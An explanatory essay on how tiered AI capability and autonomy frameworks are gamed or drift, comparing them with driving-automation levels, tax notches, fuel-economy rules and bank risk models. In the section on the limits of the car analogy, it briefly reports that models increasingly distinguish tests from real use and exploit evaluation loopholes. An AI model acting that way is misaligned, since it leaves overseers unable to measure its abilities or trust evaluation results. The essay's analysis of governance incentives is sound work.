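# Gaming and drift in tiered capability and autonomy frameworks for AI

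## What tiered frameworks are and what depends on the tier

A tiered framework sorts systems into a few ordered classes, or tiers, separated by thresholds. Companies, researchers and lawmakers all use such frameworks for AI. Some grade what a system can do, others grade how far it acts without a person, and the European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into legal risk categories. Tiered frameworks are older than today's AI. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and since 2014 the car industry has had levels of driving automation, which some AI frameworks are modeled on.

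A system's tier often has consequences. A company may have to build expensive safeguards before it releases a model in a high tier, or a regulator may take an interest in a model that it would ignore one tier down. In many frameworks, the party that would face these consequences also decides which tier applies. This leaves room for gaming, which means changing a system's label, measurement or form to get a preferred tier without the change in risk or ability that the tier should track. A tier's meaning can also change over the years while its name stays the same, which is definitional drift.

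### Four families of tiers

The driving levels come from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels that divide driving between person and machine: No Driving Automation (Level 0), Driver Assistance (1), Partial (2), Conditional (3), High (4) and Full Driving Automation (5). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards it does all the driving while switched on, though at Level 3 a person must take over when the system prompts them to. A Level 4 system can deal with its own failures within limits, such as a particular area or kind of road, and Level 5 removes the limits. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead,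 is a Level 1 feature. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while using it is still the driver, but is neglecting the role.

SAE levels reflect how much of the driving a feature takes over for a sustained period, not how advanced its technology is. Automatic emergency braking can be very sophisticated, but SAE leaves it off the scale because it steps in only for a moment. A Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly round a fixed campus loop may well be a simpler machine than a Level 2 system that steers through city traffic while its driver supervises. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, and one car can have several features at different levels.

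Nobody tests a feature to set its level, either. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes the 2018 edition of J3016, under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect design intent, meaning what the manufacturer says the feature is for. This makes some sense, because the level defines the driver's job, which has to be settled before the trip starts. That job doesn't change just because the feature performs badly. But the rule also makes the manufacturer's own statement the deciding evidence.

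The second family grades general ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, cited the SAE levels as a precedent and proposed "Levels of AGI" with two axes, performance and generality (narrow or general). The lowest performance tier, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems match at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, respectively, and Superhuman systems outperform everyone. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow. They rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but only Emerging. It wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but a general system gets the tier it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. They grade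 autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to AI as an independent agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but designers can still choose less of it.

The third family is based entirely on that separation. An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five autonomy levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels by giving one agent the same request five times, asking for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

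- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator (L2).** The two draft a plan together and split the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent leads and stops to ask for advice, for instance on which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment but may have no way to take control.
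- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it meets a login screen, an action that needs sign-off or some other obstacle.
- **Observer (L5).** The agent delivers a finished report. The user has an activity log and an off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability because the model, its tools and its environment are identical in all five versions. In the scale of Morris and colleagues, the "consultant" is the AI, which responds when someone calls on it, but in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge of the work.

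The last tiers are the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies on what the developers will test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version paired capability levels with safeguards, and Anthropic undertook to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave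 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra in the Critical tier, making it the company's first model there. OpenAI's stated reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

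### The five parts of a framework

These schemes look quite different, but each has to specify what quantity it grades, where the thresholds lie, who assigns the tier, what follows from it, and who may revise it.

| | Driving levels | Levels of AGI | Agent autonomy levels | Company thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity graded** | Share of the driving left to a person | Performance and breadth, with autonomy apart | Involvement left to the user | Ability to cause or enable severe harm |
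| **Thresholds** | A change in who does what | Human percentiles, over an open set of tasks | A change in the user's role | Described abilities, some with numbers or dates |
| **Who assigns** | The manufacturer | Nobody in particular | The developer, or an outside certifier as proposed | The developer |
| **What follows** | Nothing in J3016 itself; laws may add duties | Nothing formal | Nothing by itself; adopters may attach controls | Safeguards, or a halt to development |
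| **Who may revise** | SAE | The authoring laboratory | Its authors, or whoever adopts it | The company |

Confusion about what a tier measures causes problems even when nobody is gaming the framework. Canellas and Haga point out that names such as "Partial Driving Automation" describe only the machine, although the scale is supposed to describe how the driver and the machine divide the work. The names alone can mislead buyers into thinking that a higher number means a better car, and sellers can exploit that mistake.

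The problem with thresholds is imprecision. A wide gap between two tiers leaves room for unofficial intermediate labels such as "Level 2+". A vague threshold gives discretion to whoever runs the test, including over elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is met if a model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline is fixed, but what counts as "meaningful" is a matter of judgement.

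Self-classification means that the party that bears a tier's burdens or enjoys its benefits also assigns the tier. Carmakers classify their own features. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives organisations a way to rate agents that they have built themselves, and the person filling in the assessment picks one of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues had suggested a stricter approach, in which an outside body runs its own tests and issues a certificate.

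People have little reason, other than prestige, to game a scale on which nothing depends. But a scale's creators do not control what consequences others attach to it. SAE states that J3016 "imposes no requirements", yet Canellas and Haga found that Level 2, the level at which Tesla's system operated, was the highest that many US states allowed without formal regulation. In ARC, an agent at L5 goes straight into the highest of three risk tiers, where the recommended controls include third-party validation. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For Critical capability, its 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Safeguards also add overhead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%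 of compute.

Most of these company commitments are still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn them into legal requirements. According to GovAI, California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on them. A threshold that a company wrote for its own use can therefore shape what the law requires of it and its competitors.

Whoever can revise a framework can cause it to drift. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. The company publishes each new version with a list of differences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the Levels of AGI partial credit for being public and open to new versions, but finds no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing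 the benchmarks, which leaves both decisions to the laboratory that wrote the levels. OpenAI's thresholds were changing at the time of the Astra decision. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework as still in preparation.

So one company may write the definition, apply it to its own model, bear the consequences of the result and then edit the definition. That looks bad, but the companies answer that nobody yet knows how to write thresholds that last. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, saying that they might miss new risks or be triggered by models far less dangerous than the threshold was meant to catch. Both problems are plausible, and anyone outside the company who wrote the tests would face them too.

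### Gaming, drift and honest revision

Gaming means changing a system to get a different tier while the tier boundaries stay fixed. For example, an organisation that has built an L5 agent might want to avoid paying for third-party validation. It could add one approval prompt, which busy users click without reading. The agent would then be L4, and under ARC's rules it would fall to the middle risk tier, provided nothing else about it scores high. The risk would hardly have changed. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with another that needs one simple approval to do so, and argue that the two are about equally risky in practice. A prompt that users did read would be a real safeguard, but the agent would be labelled L4 in either case.

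Drift happens when the line between tiers moves or the term for a tier changes meaning, as "ASL" has. In 2023 Morris and colleagues could report that the best generative models of the day were "classified as an ASL-2 risk", so the label described a model. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to mean only groups of safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) accordingly defines ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. Since the rewrite of February 2026, the company has kept the term for the safeguards on its existing models but no longer uses it to set out what future models will need. Anthropic announced the 2024 change and gave its reasons, but the shared term can still mislead readers who compare a statement about ASLs from 2023 with one from 2026 and assume that both concern the same thing.

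An honest revision is a change of definition that its author discloses, explains and leaves open to checking. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities overall or the productivity of researchers. In April, the company settled on overall capabilities and quoted the old wording next to the explanation in its public log (Anthropic, 2026). That reading sets a much higher bar. In the policy's own illustration, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (three times the hardware and three times the algorithmic efficiency), so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to an 81-fold increase.

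Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to reach, which a sceptic might call a loosening. The company described the edit as mostly a clarification but acknowledged in its changelog that it made some changes of substance. The sceptic can see the old text, the new text and the reason for the edit, and can argue from them. A silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify, removes that opportunity.

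### Where the comparison with cars fails

Morris and colleagues hoped that levels of AGI would give people a clear way to discuss progress and policy, as SAE's levels had for self-driving cars. The comparison with SAE works reasonably well for agent autonomy, because Feng and colleagues also grade how work is divided between a person and a machine. In both cases, the developer decides that division when designing the system.

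Capability tiers are harder to define than levels of driving automation, because a driving feature has a bounded task and a general model does not. Engineers can list the parts of driving and ask whether the person or the machine does each one. Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and Morris and colleagues concede that the full set of tasks open to a sufficiently general intelligence is "impossible to enumerate". They propose a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding to, and they decline to say what share of it a system must pass. Suppose a model performs at the Competent level on 85 tasks out of 100. It is rated Competent if the rule requires 80% of tasks, but only Emerging if the rule requires 90%. Replacing ten of the tasks could also change its tier, even if the model stayed the same.

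Design intent does not help here either. A carmaker decides in advance that a feature will keep the car in its lane, but the developer of a general model does not choose every ability that training produces. Some come as a surprise, so someone has to test for them. These tests are becoming less dependable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Position* set its thresholds at percentiles of skilled adults, but three years later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing efforts to measure progress still lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

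## Why a jump in obligations at a threshold changes behaviour

Most tiered frameworks contain notches, which are thresholds where obligations or benefits jump instead of rising gradually. A tiny difference in a system's score can therefore make a large difference to what its developer must do. Economists have studied how people and firms respond to notches in income tax and fuel-economy rules, where they can observe thousands of cases.

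### A worked example

Suppose a framework scores each AI system's risk out of 100 and puts systems that score above 50 in an upper tier. The upper tier costs the developer a fixed amount K for extra security, audits and delay. The developer can lower the measured score by d points at a cost of c × d². The cost grows with the square of d because the first point is usually easy to remove and each further point is harder. Leaving a useful tool out of the test might remove one point, but removing ten might take retraining.

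A system that is d points above the threshold must lose d points to leave the upper tier. Lowering the score saves the developer money if c × d² is less than K, or equivalently if d is less than √(K/c). If K is $10 million and c is $0.4 million, √(K/c) is 5, so the developer of any system less than 5 points above the threshold saves money by moving it below. At a score of 54, the developer spends $6.4 million to avoid a $10 million cost. At 56, the same move would cost $14.4 million, so the developer does better to accept the upper tier.

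If obligations instead rise gradually, by $0.8 million for each point above 50, they reach $10 million at 62.5. Each point the developer takes off the score then saves $0.8 million. Once the score is down by d points, lowering it slightly further costs 2 × c × d, or $0.8 million × d, per point. The cost equals the saving when d is 1, so a system up to 1 point above the threshold drops to 50, and any system further up loses exactly 1 point.

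| Score without gaming | Cost of getting down to 50 | Score with a flat $10 million charge | Score with $0.8 million per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 | $0.1 million | 50 | 50 |
| 52 | $1.6 million | 50 | 51 |
| 54 | $6.4 million | 50 | 53 |
| 56 | $14.4 million | 56 | 55 |
| 70 | $160 million | 70 | 69 |

Gradual obligations don't stop gaming, and they even spread it, since the developer of the system at 70 now has a reason to lower its score by a point and had none before. But the damage is much smaller. With flat obligations, the system at 54 escapes all of them, whereas with gradual ones it is still subject to obligations for 3 points out of 4.

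The range of systems that move depends on the ratio of K to c. The range doubles to 10 points if either K rises to $40 million or c falls to $0.1 million. More systems therefore escape a framework's obligations when its safeguards become more expensive or its tests become easier to manipulate.

The model leaves out whether the risk falls along with the score. A developer can end up at 50 by removing dangerous knowledge from its AI system, which is what the framework is meant to encourage, or by testing the system with less effort, which games the framework.

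### Pile-ups and gaps

If scores would otherwise be spread smoothly, a notch creates a visible pile-up at the threshold and a gap just above it, because systems that would have scored between 50 and 55 all score 50 instead. Economists call the pile-up "bunching". They measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and comparing the actual count at the threshold with the curve. Gradual obligations produce a smaller pile-up and no gap, because all the higher scores shift down together.

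Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, looked for this pattern in the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax on all of it. People earning just above a threshold could take home more by working less. Kleven and Waseem found more taxpayers than expected just below the thresholds and fewer than expected just above them.

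The gaps were far from empty, though. About 90% of wage earners in the range where moving would clearly have left them better off had not moved, and neither had 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem think many of these people didn't understand the tax or weren't paying attention to it, since experienced filers made the mistake less often. Anagol, Davids and colleagues included such obstacles in their model of bunching in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (2024). The model predicts blurred pile-ups and a range above the notch that is thinned out instead of empty. They warn that the usual methods can underestimate how strongly people respond and overstate how certain the estimate is.

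A 2008 reform in Pakistan also came close to a trial of the last two columns of the table. It let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one without jumps in the total tax bill. The pile-ups and gaps at the old notches disappeared. Where the new schedule became steeper, Kleven and Waseem found at most small pile-ups, which were not statistically significant.

A pile-up is evidence that people responded to the threshold, but it doesn't show how. Kleven and Waseem compared the income that wage earners declared with the wages that third parties reported for them, which are much harder to falsify. They found that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings, and the rest was a change in what they reported. Without an independent record, honest and dishonest responses can't be told apart.

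### Cars that gained weight

AI companies have lawyers, policy staff and few products to keep track of, so they probably behave more like carmakers than like Pakistani wage earners. Japan has long set fuel-economy targets by weight class, with laxer targets for heavier cars because a single target would be harder for them to meet. Under the standard in force until 2008, the target dropped from 13 km per litre to 10.5 when a car's weight reached 1,520 kg.

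Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 configurations a year. They sorted the cars into 10 kg weight bands, fitted a smooth curve that left out the bands at the steps, and compared the curve with the actual counts there. At 1,520 kg there were 285 more configurations than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number, and those cars had gained about 115 kg on average. Across the steps of the old standard, the excess ranged from 2.1 to 8.5 times the expected number. The excess cars weighed exactly as much as each step or slightly more, because heavier cars had a laxer target.

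In 2009 the government moved the steps, and the pile-ups moved with them, which a preference for round weights among carmakers would not explain. The new steps were narrower, with mostly smaller drops in the target, and the largest pile-up was only about 4 times the expected number. This fits the notch model, in which a smaller K draws in fewer products. It isn't a clean test, because the government also began to subsidise buyers of cars that beat the new targets, which gave carmakers a separate reason to aim for the same steps.

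Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers responded to the rules by adding an average of 110 kg to about 10% of models. The added weight made those cars burn more fuel, although the policy was meant to save it. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to other people on the road, and a rough calculation puts that harm at around $1 billion a year. The carmakers really did add the weight, so this differs from falsifying a test. But it was gaming in the sense that matters for AI tiers, because they changed the product's form to get a preferred category without serving the policy's purpose.

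The simple model predicts a gap just below each step, where cars needed only a few more kilograms, but Ito and Sallee saw "no obvious holes" anywhere. The extra cars seem to have come from the whole width of the step below, probably because c varies. Adding weight is easier in some designs than in others, and a carmaker that has to meet its target only on average across its fleet can choose the easy ones. A regulator who looked only for gaps would have missed the manipulation in Japan.

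The US Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal charge on cars with poor fuel economy, rises in steps. Carmakers also face pressure from customers, because new cars must display a fuel-economy label. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for better tax treatment or a better label. The label's thresholds affected carmakers' behaviour even though a label imposes no duty.

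### Why the test doesn't work for frontier AI

The bunching test needs many cases, and frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) has too few. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions to govern such models, notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

Suppose this comes to ten models a year, and that without gaming their scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each model would have a 95% chance of missing the 5-point range above the threshold, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An observer should therefore expect that range to be empty in most years even if every developer is honest. After five years and fifty models, the chance of a gap without gaming is still about 8%. With 1,300 models, about the number of car configurations on Japan's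 market in a typical year, it would be practically zero.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the test assumes comparable scores. Companies use different evaluations and change them, and many of their thresholds are descriptions without scores. New models also tend to be more capable than old ones, so even without gaming, scores would climb past a threshold over time instead of spreading smoothly around it. A threshold set in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, gives a common number to plot, but few models would be near it.

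A pile-up below a threshold may be easier to detect among agents, because a large organisation might rate hundreds of them under a scheme such as the ARC framework of Liu and colleagues. An unusual number just below the threshold for the highest risk tier would be worth investigating. For frontier models, banking is a better guide, because researchers there found a way to detect gaming without looking for a pile-up.

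### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international Basel I agreement of 1988, the amount required depended on which of a few broad risk groups a loan fell into. Critics soon pointed out that this tiered framework gave banks a reason to choose the riskier loans within each group, because those loans earned the bank more but required no more capital.

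The Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks build their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The capital a bank needed for a loan rose smoothly with that estimate, so there was no threshold to exploit, and supervisors had to approve each model before it counted. But banks now produced the estimates themselves, and a higher estimate meant they had to hold more capital.

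Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly the largest, adopted the new model-based approach. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. Two banks could also lend to the same firm in the same year under different rules. Both estimated the chance that the firm would default, so their estimates should have been about the same.

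The estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital, which lowered the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5%. From 2008 to 2012, these lower estimates averaged 1.8%, while the actual default rate on those loans was between 2.1% and 3.0% a year. For the other loans, the estimates were about right or slightly too pessimistic. If the banks had used actual default rates for the loans under the new approach, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

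Behn and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for this result. The gap persisted through both the downturn and the recovery, so bad luck in the financial crisis doesn't explain it. Supervisors also hadn't simply approved the worst models first, since the approved models were better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. The bias was largest at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain from it. They gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks did, even for the same firm in the same year.

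In the worked example, a developer facing gradual obligations lowers its score more when obligations rise more steeply with the score. Similarly, under Basel II, banks understated risk the most for the safest borrowers. Capital requirements rose most steeply for these borrowers, so a small cut in estimated risk saved the most capital.

None of this required anyone to falsify a number. Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud, and they found no significant drop in the estimates for existing borrowers when those estimates began to count. The problem was worse in newly issued loans. They think the new rules changed what banks wanted from their models, which then became worse at measuring risk. Building a risk model involves many judgement calls, and a slight bias in each can add up to a large error that no single employee decided on. An AI developer's test team also has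 to decide how long to keep trying and which tools to give the model, so its judgements could drift in the same way.

Smoothing out a threshold therefore isn't enough if the party subject to the obligations also does the measuring. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which compare a bank's capital with its total exposure and ignore how risky each loan is. These ratios give a bank much less to manipulate. The drawback, which critics also saw in Basel I, is that safe and risky loans need the same capital.

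The German comparison also suggests a test that could work with only a few AI models. It needs two estimates of the same quantity, one from a party with money at stake and one from a party without. For example, an outside tester with equal access could score the same models as the developers. If honest disagreements are equally likely to go either way, the chance that the developer's score is lower ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Equal access is hard to arrange, though. An outsider with less time or fewer tools may fail to draw out abilities that the developer found, and that would hide a developer's bias.

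### When a higher tier is worth having

The upper tiers discussed so far bring only burdens, but some bring rewards, which encourage people to game the threshold to get above it. High school students in New York take the Regents Examinations, which teachers at their own schools used to mark. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimate that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. In a revised version, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate that an inflated score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points for a student near a pass mark. Reforms to the exams later eliminated the manipulation.

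The notch model can include rewards by adding one term, B, for what the upper tier is worth in extra sales or investment. The developer's incentive then depends on the difference between K and B. With K at $10 million and B at $13.6 million, the upper tier is worth a net $3.6 million. Dividing by c gives 9, whose square root is 3, so developers of systems that score between 47 and 50 now raise those scores to cross the threshold. If K rose above $13.6 million, the direction would reverse.

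AI tiers often carry both a burden (K) and a benefit (B) for the developer. OpenAI's Critical tier, for example, carries the strictest requirements in the company's framework, but customers and investors could also take the label as proof of a very capable model. In principle the two pressures can offset each other, and if K and B were equal, a developer would gain nothing from gaming in either direction.

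That only works if the developer has to give everyone the same answer. A company that can describe its product one way to regulators and another way to customers avoids K and still gets B. The German banks did something similar when they reported lower default risk on the loans where the estimate determined capital, yet charged those borrowers more on average (8.8% interest, against 7.9% on the other loans). The same loan could thus look safe in the bank's report and risky in its interest rate. Similarly, a company selling an AI agent could rate it as a closely supervised assistant in a risk assessment while telling customers that it can run a department alone.

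## Labels placed between the official tiers

A company can use an intermediate label, such as "Level 2+", to suggest to customers that its product is almost at Level 3 while still describing it to regulators as Level 2. The product is still officially Level 2, so the company has only that tier's duties.

In the notch model, such a label can be more profitable than the real tier while bringing in much less revenue. In the last example, the upper tier cost the developer $10 million and brought in $13.6 million, a net gain of $3.6 million. Suppose the developer instead stays below the threshold and uses a label that attracts some of the same customers. The label costs almost nothing, because the developer doesn't have to change the system or its score, so it is the better deal once it brings in more than $3.6 million, about 26% of what the real tier would have brought in.

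### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

The driving-technology company Mobileye uses "Level 2+", and Mercedes-Benz uses "Level 2++" for a system called MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. According to The Autopian's *PSA*, Mercedes turned its attention to that system as it announced it was dropping its Level 3 system. Mercedes may have had other reasons, but the model predicts this switch from Level 3 to Level 2++.

The labels have no agreed meaning. A commenter on the article recalled that "L2+" first meant hands-free systems that worked only on certain stretches of road, and that "L2++" was added later for systems that also worked elsewhere. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, uses "Level 2+" for systems that can make turns. A car that can drive hands-free only along a motorway, without making turns, is therefore Level 2+ by the commenter's definition but Level 2 by Koopman's.

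SAE International's *J3016* (2021) does not allow for either label. Its six levels are "discrete and mutually exclusive", and a series of yes-or-no questions separates them. A feature that needs constant supervision is Level 2, however rarely the driver has to step in.

The standard also describes only the minimum that a feature does at each level. A carmaker can add automatic lane changes, traffic-light recognition and turns at junctions to a Level 2 feature, and the feature stays at Level 2 as long as the driver is expected to supervise. Level 2 is therefore very wide, and companies with products near the top of it want a way to stand out. SAE's 2021 revision did little to change this. Its main clarification, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), concerned the line between Levels 3 and 4. The edition that SAE publishes jointly with the International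 Organization for Standardization is now listed for revision.

Buyers struggle even with the official levels. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 drivers in July 2018 for *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. Each driver read the names and definitions of six types of automation and ticked which of four tasks they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. Drivers got one point for each task they marked correctly and averaged 2.77 out of 4, compared with about 2 for ticking boxes at random.

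Of these drivers, 111 saw SAE's wording and 181 saw plainer alternatives, which were not consistently better. "Supervised Driving" scored about 2.6, not significantly different from "Partial Driving Automation", SAE's name for Level 2. Of the six best alternatives, two scored significantly better than SAE's terms and two scored significantly worse. Drivers understood the lowest and highest levels best. The plainer version of Level 4 had the worst score, at most 1.62, which is lower than random ticking would produce.

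The respondents were over 60 on average, and the researchers recruited them through university websites, so the exact scores may not hold for car buyers in general. The survey also didn't ask about "Level 2+". But the respondents had a definition in front of them when they answered, while someone who sees "Level 2+" in an advertisement usually doesn't. Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding", which would classify the user of a Level 2++ car as driving.

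### Refusing the labels or defining them

The Autopian argues that carmakers and journalists should stop using such labels because the levels describe who is responsible, and a plus sign can't make a driver slightly less responsible. It compares a Level 2++ car to a very bright six-year-old, who still can't be left home alone for a weekend. The argument is right about J3016, and a regulator could easily apply it by treating any level with a plus sign or a decimal as wrong.

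But refusing the labels also loses information. Keeping a car in its lane on a motorway is a very different task from driving it through a city, and the supervising driver has to watch for different things. If both systems are just called "Level 2", a buyer can't tell them apart and a lawmaker can't easily write a rule for only one of them.

In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) argues that lawmakers should define "Level 2+" because the industry will use the term anyway. In 2022 he had called it a made-up marketing term and warned that companies would abuse it to evade regulation, and he still acknowledges that J3016 outlaws the notation. Under his definition, a feature is Level 2+ if it meets the requirements for Level 2 and can also change roads at an intersection or interchange. A system that takes an exit ramp would therefore qualify, while one that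 only changes lanes on the same road would stay at Level 2. His main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

Koopman would regulate these systems together with Level 3 because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. The better the automation gets, the less closely they watch it, and they may react too slowly when it makes a mistake. Turns are harder to supervise because the driver may not know that the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic until it starts to move. Koopman therefore thinks the car has to stay safe for 10 or 30 seconds, or sometimes longer, while the driver refocuses on driving, which is closer to what people expect of a Level 3 system.

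Under Koopman's proposal, the label would still earn carmakers prestige, but it would also cost them money, because moving these systems into the Level 3 group would remove much of the regulatory advantage that Level 2 has had in many US states. The proposal would also create a new cutoff that carmakers could design around. A carmaker could build a system that handles everything except turns, or one that asks the driver to tap a lever before each turn, and argue that the driver made the turn. Koopman expects edge cases of this kind and leaves the legal wording to others. Still, a tester can see whether a car turns at a junction, so this criterion is harder to manipulate than a manufacturer's statement of design intent.

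### China's three classes of Level 2

On 27 June 2026, China's standards authorities approved GB 47955-2026, a mandatory safety standard that defines classes of Level 2 systems and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In an announcement carried by the Beijing News (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology divides these systems into basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted driving, with safety requirements for each. It reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have some Level 2 system, and that more than 30% have the navigation-assisted kind.

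The boundaries depend on what the car does. China's National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization (2025) explained them in its drafting notes for the September 2025 draft.

| Class | Where it may operate | Lane changes | Main requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic single-lane** | Motorways and expressways | None | Most of an existing voluntary standard, plus new duties |
| **Basic multi-lane** | Motorways and expressways | Only when the driver starts them | Most of a second voluntary standard, plus new duties |
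| **Navigation-assisted** | City streets too, if the system is built for them | The system may start them | All the general requirements, with track and road tests |

The draft lists 46 track tests for navigation-assisted systems, though not every test applies to every system. If a system works at night, 16 of the tests have to be repeated in the dark. Road tests last 72 hours for each kind of road, so a system for both motorways and city streets needs 144 hours. Most of the track tests use the highest speed that a driver can set, so a carmaker cannot offer customers 120 km/h and pass those tests at 80 km/h.

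Systems in all three classes must monitor the driver. In the draft, a driver who looks away from the road gets a first prompt after at most 5 seconds, a stronger one 3 seconds later and a demand to take control 5 seconds after that. If the driver still doesn't respond, a car with the navigation-assisted system must begin stopping within another 10 seconds. The sequence takes up to 23 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 770 metres. A driver who repeatedly ignores the prompts loses use of the system for at least 30 minutes.

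The Chinese draft also requires reminders to hold the wheel at all times. The United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems, R171, lets carmakers suppress those reminders on motorways at up to 130 km/h. A hands-free motorway system, which is what some engineers mean by "Level 2+", could therefore meet the UN rules but fail the Chinese ones.

Koopman would probably not be satisfied, because the driver remains responsible in all three classes. He questions whether monitoring, which the Chinese drafters rely on heavily, can keep people quick to react after hours of monotony. Crash data from cars built to the new standard could help settle this, but those cars are not on the road yet. China is also writing a mandatory standard for the higher tiers, Levels 3 and 4, which TechNode reports will take effect on 1 July 2027.

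The unofficial labels are less certain to disappear. Wang (2026), in *L2强标落地* (roughly, "The mandatory L2 standard arrives"), predicts the end of claims such as "L2.5", "L2.9" and "L2++". Li (2025), in *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, reported that the draft was meant to curb marketing terms such as "zero takeover". But the ministry's announcement sets requirements for systems and does not ban names. A carmaker might still advertise "L2++", although it could no longer use the vagueness of Level 2 to avoid the duties that come with navigation-assisted driving.

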